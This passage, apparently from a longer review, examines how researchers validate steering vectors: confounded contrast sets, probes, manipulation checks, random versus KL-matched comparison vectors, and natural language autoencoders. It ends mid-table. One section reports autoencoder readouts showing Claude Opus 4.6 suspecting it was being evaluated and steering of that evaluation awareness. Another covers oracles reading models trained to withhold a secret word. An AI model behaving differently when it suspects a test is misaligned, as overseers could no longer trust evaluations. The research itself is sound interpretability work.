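Here c is the shift due to the target concept, and uₖ is the shift due to some other feature k. The shares of examples with that feature are pₖ⁺ in the half with the concept and pₖ⁻ in the half without it. Here is an invented contrast set for gratitude:

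| Feature | Grateful examples | Other examples | Amount in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic is family | 80% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Written in the first person | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Answer is the letter A | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The vector contains half of the shift for family topics and the whole shift for the letter A. Other features can enter the vector in the same way. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, grammar, shared words, answer format and task framing among the ways in which the two halves often differ.

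Researchers can fix this by balancing the contrast set so that each unwanted feature is equally common in both halves. Here, the researcher would write grateful and other examples on the same topics and make A the matching answer half the time. Both unwanted terms in the formula then become zero. Researchers can also use minimal pairs, which differ as little as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Topic, length and grammar are the same within a pair, but one sentence always contains the word "happy" and the other "sad", so the vector may represent the words as well as the emotion. Pairs that express happiness without naming it would help to separate the emotion from the words.

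Balancing only covers features the researcher has thought of, and it can fail if features interact, for instance if family topics change the activation more in grateful texts than in others. Some features are also part of the concept. Gratitude usually involves a benefactor, so to include one in both halves of a contrast set, researchers need stories for the non-grateful half in which someone receives help and feels resentful or indifferent.

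### When two concepts share a direction

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied validity and plausibility, two concepts that are easy to distinguish by definition. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion. They counted a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world.

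Bertolazzi and colleagues used 1,280 arguments that covered all four combinations of valid or invalid reasoning with plausible or implausible conclusions. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. The researchers built one vector from the model's judgements of validity and another from its judgements of whether statements were true. In their two main models, the two vectors had an average similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. The validity vector's similarity to vectors for two unrelated concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13.

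The vectors' effects also overlapped. At some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector often reversed the model's judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity vector often reversed its judgements of truth. The bias toward plausible conclusions tended to be stronger in combinations of model and prompt where the two vectors were more similar.

Some of this similarity may come from how the researchers sorted the examples. The arguments were balanced, but the researchers grouped them by the model's own answers, because they wanted to study what the model treats as valid. This made the contrast set unbalanced. From the reported error rates, we can estimate that about 70% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The sorting can't explain all of the similarity, though, because the vectors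 were about as similar when the models reasoned step by step, which made their answers far less biased. The vectors may also be similar because both include a general tendency to accept a claim, since "valid" and "true" are both forms of approval. The two control concepts would not reveal this tendency.

This overlap would make an experimental result hard to interpret. If a researcher adds the validity vector and the model accepts more arguments, it may be treating them as valid or just treating their conclusions as true. Arguments with made-up words would help, because a conclusion like "some blickets are daxes" is neither plausible nor implausible.

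Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the bias by adding the difference between the model's average activations on the two tasks. Qwen2.5-32B had been on average 35 percentage points more accurate when the answer suggested by plausibility was correct, and this gap fell to 7 points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the gains on some arguments came with losses on others.

### Why behaviour cannot single out one vector

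Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that researchers can never work out from a model's behaviour alone which direction is responsible for it. They claim that for any steering vector, infinitely many others pointing in different directions have the same effect on the output.

The proof uses an approximation that works for small pushes. If o(h) stands for the model's scores for each possible next token, adding a vector v at strength c gives

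o(h + c·v) ≈ o(h) + c · J · v

J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each score changes when each entry of the activation changes. Its null space is the set of vectors v₀ for which J · v₀ = 0, which means that adding them has no effect on the scores. For any such v₀,

J · (v + v₀) = J · v + J · v₀ = J · v

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

In the two-number example, suppose the activation's two entries are gratitude and cheerfulness, and the output depends only on their sum, so that J = (1, 1). Adding (2, 1) raises the output by 3. So does adding (3, 0), which is pure gratitude, or (0, 3), which is pure cheerfulness. The last two differ by (3, −3), which is in the null space. Nobody could tell from the output which of the three vectors the experimenter had added.

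It is less clear whether real models have exact equivalents like these. A model usually has many more possible tokens than entries in its activations, so J need not have a null space. The argument relies on evidence that many directions have very little effect, which is a weaker claim than that they have no effect. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference is always in the null space.

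Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. They added random vectors at right angles to each one and used separate classifiers to score the text for the trait. The added vectors changed the scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. The researchers treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

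But someone who thinks only the original vector matters would also expect the trait scores to stay the same, because adding a vector at right angles to it leaves the original push in place. The extra vectors were not in the null space either. When they were as long as the steering vector, they changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did, whereas a vector in the null space would have changed them by approximately zero. The trait classifiers mostly did not detect these changes in the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly verify the null space their proof assumes.

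In another test, they compared each vector with one from a different extraction method. The pairs had similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but led to similar trait scores. This is closer to what the theory predicts, although two vectors with little effect would also produce similar scores.

Exact equivalence therefore remains unproven for these models, but very different vectors can still pass the same behavioural test. Researchers can sometimes tell such vectors apart by comparing readings along them. In the example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same effect on the output, but a text that is both grateful and gloomy gives a high reading along one and a low reading along the other.

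The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the plain mean difference than the direction that detected best. A good detector gives less weight to variation unrelated to the concept, and this changes its direction. Researchers should therefore validate the vector they add, not a detector with the same name. A weak steering effect does not prove that a vector is misnamed. According to *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), vectors for mathematical concepts have only a small effect on the content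 of a model's text, which makes steering a weak way to validate them.

### A full test: good and bad outcomes in a maze

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both readings and steering to test whether their own direction for valence represents how good or bad an outcome is, or something that usually accompanies it. Other researchers had found directions related to reward and suggested that they might bear on the welfare of AI systems.

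In one experiment, a language model makes 15 moves through a maze described in text. At some point an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile that adds or subtracts 15 points. In half of the runs, a message announces which tile three steps earlier, so both good and bad outcomes occur with and without warning. After the wind, a report gives the change in score either as a number or in words. All the models could correctly state whether their score had gone up or down, so they had the same information about the outcome in each case.

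The researchers took the mean difference between good and bad outcomes in one condition, then used it to tell good from bad in another, on mazes they had held back. They measured success by the probability that a random good outcome gets a higher reading than a random bad one, which is 0.5 by chance. The share of the signal that carries over is

retained signal = (success in the new condition − 0.5) / (success in the original condition − 0.5)

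In Qwen3-4B, for example, a direction derived from numeric reports had a success rate of 0.670 on numeric reports and 0.648 on verbal ones. Measured as the success rate above 0.5, it retained 0.148 / 0.170 = 0.87 of its signal on verbal reports.

| Model | Numeric to verbal | Verbal to numeric | Announced to unannounced, numeric reports | Announced to unannounced, verbal reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
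| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The "numeric to verbal" column is good convergent evidence, since the direction doesn't depend on one way of writing the outcome. Transfer from verbal to numeric was weaker in most models. Gemma's value of 1.61 is high only because its original signal was very weak (0.579).

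The discriminant evidence was much weaker. If the direction represented how good the outcome is, an earlier announcement should make no difference once the model has the result. But directions from announced runs kept only 24% to 55% of their signal in unannounced runs with numeric reports.

These figures make the failure look somewhat worse than it was, because outcomes were harder to detect in unannounced runs. In Qwen3-4B, even a direction built from unannounced runs had a success rate of only 0.670 on such runs, compared with 0.580 for the direction built from announced runs. Relative to the direction built from unannounced runs, the one built from announced runs retained about half of the available signal in three of the models and all of it in Gemma.

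More direct evidence comes from Qwen3-4B. In transcripts of announced runs, the researchers replaced the good announcement with the bad one, or the reverse, and left everything else unchanged. This slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind. Swapping the sentence about where the wind had carried the model removed only 18% of the difference, but that sentence gave only a location, so it contained less information about the outcome than the announcement did.

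Li and colleagues also tested predictions of the kind that Cronbach and Meehl recommend. If the direction represents anticipated value, the difference between readings for good and bad outcomes should grow as an announced outcome approaches. It did in three models but shrank in Gemma. The readings should also help predict how many points the model will still gain or lose, but they barely improved predictions based on other information, such as the model's position.

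In Qwen3-4B, the researchers added the direction to runs without an announcement, matching the size of the shift that a bad announcement normally causes. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions of the same size and about 41% for a real bad announcement. When the researchers removed the direction from runs with an announcement, good and bad announcements still led to different moves 30.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% before. So the direction can influence the model's moves, but the model's response to an announcement hardly depends on it, at least at that layer. The model may use other layers or recover the information from earlier tokens.

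After further training on mazes, the direction predicted future points much better, and removing it at three layers reduced the effect of announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before training. But it still retained only 0.40 of its signal between announced and unannounced runs. The comparison before and after training comes from a single training run.

Researchers can still say that the direction carries information about good and bad outcomes, that it can affect some choices, and that its readings depend on how the model learned of the outcome. The results count against calling it a measure of how good an outcome is regardless of what came before it. They are compatible with theories in which valence depends partly on expectations, but to support such a theory, researchers would have to predict how expectations change the readings, for instance that a surprise reward will give a higher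 reading than an expected one. Without such predictions, someone using the direction to monitor a model's welfare might conclude that one outcome was better for the model than another, when the only difference was that the model had been told about one of them in advance.

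## How can the concept be measured separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain?

Suppose a researcher adds an honesty vector to a model, sees fewer false answers, and concludes that the vector made the model more honest, which reduced the false answers. This argument is circular if the drop in false answers is the only evidence that honesty rose. Any vector that reduced false answers would pass this check, including one that only made the model refuse more questions.

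Researchers need an independent readout of the target concept, meaning a measure that shares no data or methods with the intervention or with the scoring of the outcome. A judge's rating of how honest the steered answers sound isn't independent. It is based on the same answers used to score the outcome, so whatever changed those answers can affect both measurements.

### A repair that only changed the answer

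*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, introduced above, shows how misleading the outcome can be on its own. The main model tested was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. Its task was to label pairs of statements as "entailment" if the second follows from the first, or "contradiction" if they conflict. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model labelled nearly all the entailments correctly but none of the 4,957 contradictions, because it almost always answered "entailment".

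The researchers built a vector from the difference between contradictions the model judged correctly when the prompt included worked examples and contradictions it misjudged. Adding this vector only on contradiction questions raised accuracy on those questions to 100%. Entailment questions were unaffected, but only because the researchers knew which questions these were and left the vector out.

They then added the same vector while the model answered 500 entailment questions. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of false "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. A model that had learned to recognise contradictions should not make so many more of these errors. They conclude that the vector had a label bias, making the answer "contradiction" more likely whatever the question. They call their test Cross-Rule Transfer because it applies the vector to rules that the model already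 handles well.

Several controls support the diagnosis:

- The researchers skipped steering and directly raised the model's score for the answer "contradiction". On three other reasoning benchmarks, this gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector.
- On those benchmarks, the vector changed accuracy from 50% to 50%, from 71% to 29% and from 54% to 46%. Each pair adds up to 100%, as it must if every answer switches from one label to the other.
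- The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Adding the vector only at the final answer produced the full improvement, while adding it only during the reasoning produced none.

The last of these is the most convincing because it shows that the vector worked without changing the reasoning. Two other controls are harder to interpret. The researchers converted the vector for a different model, Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, where it raised accuracy on contradictions from 6.2% to 96.6%. This could mean that the two models have similar representations of the answer word, or of contradiction itself. The researchers also built a vector after randomly relabelling the successes and failures, and it too "repaired" every contradiction. They say it still pointed along the difference between the labels. But random relabelling should cancel that difference on average, so this vector may have pointed toward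 "contradiction" by chance.

The study shows less about steering in general. Every success in the contrast set ended with the word "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment", so the vector almost certainly contained the difference between the two words. The researchers suggest ways of balancing the set but don't test them. Their main case is also a single small model, and the Qwen model could not serve as a second case because it answered only 45.2% of the entailment questions correctly to begin with.

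The results at different steering strengths are also inconsistent. According to the text, no strength restored the recognition of contradictions without damaging entailments. But the table shows perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If the table is right, weaker steering might have restored the recognition of contradictions without that damage.

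Cross-Rule Transfer is still a useful test, and it needs no access to activations. It uses questions on which the two explanations predict different answers, much as Gao and colleagues did by reassigning the answer letters. However, the researchers go too far in treating every vector that passes the test as a genuine repair of reasoning. Suppose a vector made the model answer "contradiction" whenever a name appeared twice in the conclusion. The model would flag "Alice is married to Alice" but not "Bob is a friend of Alice", so the vector would pass without improving the model's logic.

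### Why a probe can pass automatically

Another option is to look for the concept in the model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the activations the model produces while reading it. A researcher could train a probe to recognise gratitude and test whether its score rises when the model runs with the gratitude vector.

This check is worthless if the probe and the vector come from the same contrast set. A linear probe scores an activation h by multiplying it by a list of weights w, so adding the vector v at strength c gives

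w · (h + c·v) = w · h + c·(w · v)

Since v is the mean difference between the two halves of the contrast set, w · v is the difference between the probe's average scores on those halves. Any probe that separates the halves gives the grateful half a higher average, so w · v is positive. Adding v therefore raises the score on every input, however the halves differ. If all the grateful examples contained the letter A, the vector and the probe could both represent the letter A, and the check would still pass.

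In the earlier two-number example, v was (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives the two grateful examples an average score of 5.5 and the other two an average of 2.5. The difference is 3, so steering at strength 0.5 raises the score of any activation by 1.5.

Testing the probe on held-out examples doesn't help if they have the same accidental features as the training examples. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, trained probes to distinguish people's writing about gratitude from their writing about a morning routine. The probes were 100% accurate on held-out texts at all 14 layers tested, but so was a classifier based only on which words people had used.

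Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use one set of texts to make an intervention and another to train the probes that check it. They select the second set so that the target property and the other property they measure occur independently. Without this selection, a gratitude probe trained on new stories would still partly detect cheerfulness if stories about gratitude were usually cheerful.

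The layer where the researcher applies the probe also matters. At the layer that receives the vector, the probe can only detect what the researcher just added. At a later layer, it can show whether the model carried the concept forward.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues use these probes to give an intervention two scores. Completeness measures how fully it changed the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changed other properties. Both rely on the total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

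completeness = 1 − δ(P after, P goal)

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q after, Q before) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

P stands for the probe's probabilities for the target property, and Q for its probabilities for another property. The goal is a probability of 1 for the value the researcher wants. Dividing by m, the largest possible distance from the starting probabilities, scales selectivity from 0 to 1. With several other properties, the researcher averages their selectivity scores. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

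Suppose a researcher adds a gratitude vector, and two independent probes give these invented probabilities:

| Probe | Before | After | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheerful | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The gratitude probe ends 0.1 short of its target, so completeness is 0.9. The cheerfulness probe moved by 0.3, and the most it could have moved was 0.6, from 0.4 to 1. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.64.

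The harmonic mean matters because an intervention that changes nothing has a perfect selectivity of 1. Its completeness here is 0.2, so its ordinary average would be 0.6, not far below the vector's 0.7, but its harmonic mean is only 0.33.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The researchers tried to change whether the model represented the subject as singular or plural without changing its representation of the other noun. Here are the final-layer results for three of the methods, each at its most reliable setting:

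| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: switches the property to its other value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: switches the property, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: removes the property, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

No method was both fully complete and fully selective, and the best method depended on the layer. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable. More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on the model's choice of verb.

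Removal is meant to make the probe give every value of the concept the same probability. The low scores for removal may partly reflect a problem with the probes, which were trained only on ordinary sentences. Every noun in those sentences is singular or plural, so the probes' output may mean little for an activation that encodes neither. A probe may be equally unreliable on activations that a strong steering vector has pushed far from their usual range.

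The measures need adjusting for a concept that comes in degrees. A goal probability of 1 encourages the researcher to push as hard as possible, but an experiment on gratitude usually needs only an ordinary amount of it. The researcher could instead set the goal to the probe's average output on texts about something such as an unexpected favour, so that pushing past that level would reduce completeness. Selectivity also depends on which other properties are measured. If the researcher in the example had tested for verb tense instead of cheerfulness, the vector might have looked perfectly selective.

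### A questionnaire for the model

Fan ran one of the few steering experiments with an explicit manipulation check, to test whether a steering vector can replace a writing task like that of DeSteno and colleagues when a language model stands in for the participants.

Fan gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct profiles of 100 real people and had it answer a survey as each of them. In one version of the experiment, the model first wrote about an event that had made the person grateful, or about the person's morning routine. In the other version, Fan added a gratitude vector at three middle layers instead of having the model write. The vector came from 506 texts that people had written for the same two tasks in an earlier study. Fan tested four strengths of the vector, one push in the opposite direction, and a baseline with neither writing nor vector.

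Survey participants first rated how grateful, thankful and appreciative they felt, which was the manipulation check. They then rated their elevation, which includes feeling moved and uplifted. This was a proximal measure, meaning a state closely related to gratitude. Last, they rated their concern for people harmed by tariffs, a distal measure, meaning one only loosely related to gratitude. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

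| Condition | Gratitude | Elevation | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote about gratitude | 4.85 | 3.70 | 6.51 |
| Wrote about morning routine | 3.75 | 3.12 | 6.49 |
| No writing, no vector | 3.85 | 3.51 | 6.07 |
| Vector, strength 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 6.33 |
| Vector, strength 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 6.25 |
| Vector, strength 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 6.61 |
| Vector, strength 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 6.56 |
| Vector, strength −2.5 | 3.75 | 3.62 | 5.89 |

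The writing task raised gratitude by 1.10 points, compared with 0.81 for the people in the earlier study and 1.33 for GPT-4.1, a larger model also tested in that study. The vector raised gratitude too, and by more at higher strengths. Fan drew a straight line between the results at strengths 2.5 and 3.2 to estimate that the vector would match the effect of writing at about 2.7 and exceed it above that.

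The two treatments matched on the manipulation check but not on elevation. The same straight-line method puts elevation at about 4.75 for a strength of 2.7, one point higher than after writing. Part of that gap comes from skipping the writing task, so comparing each treatment with its own baseline is fairer. Writing raised gratitude by 1.10 and elevation by 0.58, while the vector raised gratitude by 1.00 and elevation by about 1.24. The vector therefore produced more than twice as much elevation for a similar rise in gratitude. A researcher who looked only at the manipulation check would have called the treatments equivalent.

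The baseline without a vector also helps separate the vector's effect from the effect of leaving out the writing task. With the vector at strength 1.8, elevation was about 0.6 points higher than after writing about a morning routine. Leaving out the writing task, without any vector, accounted for around 0.4 points of that difference. The vector's remaining effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

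Fan repeated the experiment with a feeling of lacking control. Even the weakest vector had a larger effect than the writing task, so no strength in the range tested matched it. The distal measure, desire for predictability, was about the same whether the model had written about lacking control (5.50) or having it (5.38). But a vector that pushed toward being in control lowered it to 4.73, from a baseline of 5.29. The prompt and questions were the same with and without the vector, so the vector must have caused the drop.

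The strongest push toward *lacking* control also lowered the desire for predictability, to 4.75. If this desire depended on a feeling of control, we would expect opposite pushes to have opposite effects. The score may reflect how the steered model used the scale, since three of the eight questions are reverse-scored and answering 7 to every question would also give 4.75. The fatigue questions in the same survey are some evidence against this explanation for the push toward being in control, because the model's score on them was too low to come from repeating one answer. Scores on the individual questions could show whether the model repeated one answer.

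The study has two other limitations. Concern about tariffs was already at about 6.5 out of 7, so gratitude had little room to increase it. At the highest strength, only 72% of the gratitude surveys and 77% of the control surveys were readable, and the averages exclude the rest.

The manipulation check was also not fully independent of the vector. Fan computed the vector from the writing together with its instructions, and only one set of instructions contained the word "grateful", the same word the check asked the model to rate. Fan acknowledges that the vector may represent topic and wording at least as much as emotion. Whether models can report on their own states is a separate question, because the model in this study was answering for someone else. Its ratings show how grateful it represented that person as being.

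### Ratings by people and by other models

People can rate the steered text instead. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated unsteered texts and texts from a model steered toward six emotions at seven strengths. Between no steering and the highest strength, the average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 out of 7 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. The average rating for surprise fell slightly, so the surprise vector failed the check.

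Individual raters often disagreed. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all raters agree, was only 0.24 to 0.43 for single raters on five of the emotions, but 0.71 to 0.87 for averages of ten raters. A researcher who reads some outputs alone and decides that they sound grateful is therefore relying on a weak measurement.

The raters also noticed changes that an automatic classifier mostly missed. When the researchers steered toward anger, people saw more disgust and sadness as well, and when they steered toward fear, people also saw more sadness. In the classifier's scores, the emotions that the researchers had not targeted mostly stayed level or fell. (Anger was an exception, since disgust rose more than anger itself.)

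Diallo and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier is more selective than people. But its scores are probabilities that add up to 1, so when the score for one emotion rises, the combined score for the others must fall. This makes the classifier a poor test of specificity, because it tends to show an effect specific to one emotion even if the text expresses several. People rated each emotion on its own scale, so their ratings could all rise together.

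Language models cost less than human raters, and Diallo and colleagues found that a model's ratings of how comprehensible the texts were followed a similar pattern to people's. The same model had written the texts, however. This is risky when testing whether a concept changed, because the judge may share the associations that shaped the vector. If a vector meant to represent gratitude also captures politeness, a judge that associates the two will count added politeness as gratitude. Researchers should compare a judge's ratings with those of people and measure how often it finds the concept in unsteered text.

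Both kinds of rating describe text, so the check is circular if the outcome is a property of the same text. Researchers can avoid this by using separate tasks. For example, a model steered with a gratitude vector could write a diary entry for people to rate and, in a separate run, choose between sums of money. The ratings would then show whether the vector makes the model write more gratefully, but not whether the same change was present when it made the choices.

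### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools produce a plain-language readout directly from the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three of them. The logit lens shows which words the model would favour if its output came straight from a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation without needing a question.

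Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the autoencoder from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation h into a short text. The other copy sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. They train both to reduce the average squared error

|h − h rebuilt|²

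so the text has to carry information about the activation. After training, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

This method has two advantages as a manipulation check. The training uses ordinary text without labels for gratitude or any other target concept, so the tool doesn't pick up the accidental features of the contrast set. Its descriptions can also include concepts the researcher never thought to measure. Probes for gratitude and cheerfulness will miss a vector that makes the model represent the user as rich, but a free description might mention the user's wealth.

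Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommend, by predicting how often the descriptions should suggest that the model suspected a test. The descriptions suggested this more often in evaluations than in real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. They also changed as predicted when the researchers steered the model's evaluation awareness. These results held even in transcripts where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. A language model scored the descriptions, and it agreed with the researchers on 97% of the 186 that they graded by hand.

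Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the autoencoders' descriptions mention the concept a steering vector adds. They added vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while it processed unrelated documents. They left out xylophones because that vector didn't make the model talk about them. The standard autoencoder was trained on layer 24, but its descriptions mentioned the added concept more often when it was given activations from layer 12 or 18. So a vector may have strengthened the model's representation of gratitude even if the description of one layer doesn't mention it. A version that used 28 layers at once was more sensitive.

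The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more accurate than those about specific details, and that statements recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by rewarding true statements about the text, but this also made the tool less sensitive to steering. This may be because the reward teaches the tool to describe what is in the text, while steering deliberately adds a concept that is not in the text.

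Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that training these autoencoders rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does. A party guest can point someone out to a friend as "the man with the martini" even if the man's glass contains water. Similarly, the word "gratitude" might help rebuild an activation that really represents a polite tone.

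Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this objection. In one, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave one although the user asked for an odd number. The researchers took the description of an activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt the activation from both versions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. This part of the description therefore corresponded to something that affects the model's behaviour. But the researchers would have to repeat the experiment for each statement they want to rely on, and a similar edit to the rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

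Activation oracles raise a further problem, because their answers come with no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word but did not reveal it. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful information. Listing the possible answers and having the oracle score each one worked much better.

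A researcher with a gratitude vector could do the same by listing gratitude alongside cheerfulness, politeness, relief and wealth, then comparing the scores with and without the vector. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested only secret words, so the researcher would first need to check that the oracle distinguishes these concepts in ordinary text.

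## Would another push of the same size have had the same effect?

Suppose a gratitude vector makes a model more patient, and an independent readout confirms that gratitude rose. The model could still have become more patient because the push disrupted it in a general way, as a push of the same size in any direction might. To test for this, researchers repeat the experiment with a null direction, a comparison vector that should lack the target concept, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as much.

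Comparison vectors often change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) steered models that were grading text. In one test, the real vectors raised the average rating from 3.44 to 4.61, while ten sets of random vectors of the same length all lowered it, to between 1.80 and 2.21. The gap between real and random vectors was more than twice the real vectors' own effect, so researchers should compare the real vector with no steering as well as with random steering.

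### Why random vectors are a weak comparison

The usual null direction is a vector of random numbers, scaled to the same length as the real one. If activations have d entries, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed vector averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so the standard deviation is 0.016, and about 95% of random vectors lie within two degrees of perpendicular to the real one.

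*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) is a typical example. Its random vectors had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with a direction for declining to answer, and they produced no clear change in a single run. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't explain the effect, but it doesn't test directions that partly resemble the real one. Drawing more random vectors wouldn't help, because nearly all of them would be close to perpendicular too.

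Random vectors may also disturb the model less than other vectors of the same length. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly points where they vary little. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed the activations of a small model as it processed about 2 million tokens. Random directions changed its predictions less than equally long pushes along the difference between two activations, whether those activations were real or artificial ones with realistic variances and correlations.

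This weakness had already misled researchers into calling sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors pathological. They had found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed predictions much more than a random push of the same length did. When Lee and Heimersheim used the more realistic comparisons, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful, although the results varied by layer.

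### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

One remedy is to give every vector the strength at which it disturbs unrelated text equally. The standard measure is off-target KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

κ = average over unrelated prompts of Σ p(t) · ln[p(t) / p′(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability of the next token t without the vector, p′(t) is its probability with the vector, and the sum covers all tokens. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29%, the KL is about 0.10.

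For small pushes,

κ ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

where c is the steering strength and F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its activations. The product vᵀFv is the sensitivity along v. Suppose it is 0.16 for a gratitude vector and 0.01 for a random vector of the same length. At a strength of 1, their KLs are 0.08 and 0.005, so the random vector disturbs the model a sixteenth as much. KL grows with the square of the strength, so the researcher has to push four times as hard along the random vector to match the two.

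The same approximation shows why this comparison is fairer. If s is a score for the outcome and ∇s is the direction in which it rises fastest, then

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Vectors of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. Fixing κ instead removes this difference, so the vectors differ only in how much they change the outcome.

Whether two vectors match depends on which unrelated prompts are used. Vectors with the same KL on news articles may have very different KLs on questions about money. The average KL also doesn't show which abilities suffer, but side-effect benchmarks can test that. *FishBack* (2026) defines "off-target" differently. It leaves out the concept's own words and measures changes in the relative probabilities of all other words, so a gratitude vector's extra thank-yous don't count as damage.

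Interventions that remove a direction need a separate check, because removing directions of equal length can change an activation by different amounts. Removing (1, 0) from the activation (1, 3) changes it by 1, while removing (0, 1) changes it by 3. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) measured the edits in several models and found that comparison directions of equal length sometimes caused changes more than three times as large as the real direction did, and sometimes less than a tenth as large.

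### Comparison vectors that resemble the real one

A harder test uses random combinations of the few directions along which the model's activations vary most. These vectors move activations in ways that are normal for the model.

Another kind of comparison vector comes from the researcher's own contrast set after scrambling the labels. For each pair, the researcher flips a coin to decide which example counts as having the concept, then averages the differences as before:

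v scrambled = (1/N) · Σ εᵢ · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and εᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. This keeps the texts and the method but removes the consistent link to the concept. The earlier two-pair example had differences of (3, 1) and (1, 1) and a real vector of (2, 1), so there are four possible scramblings:

| Sign of pair 1 | Sign of pair 2 | Scrambled vector | Cosine with the real vector |
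|---|---|---|---|
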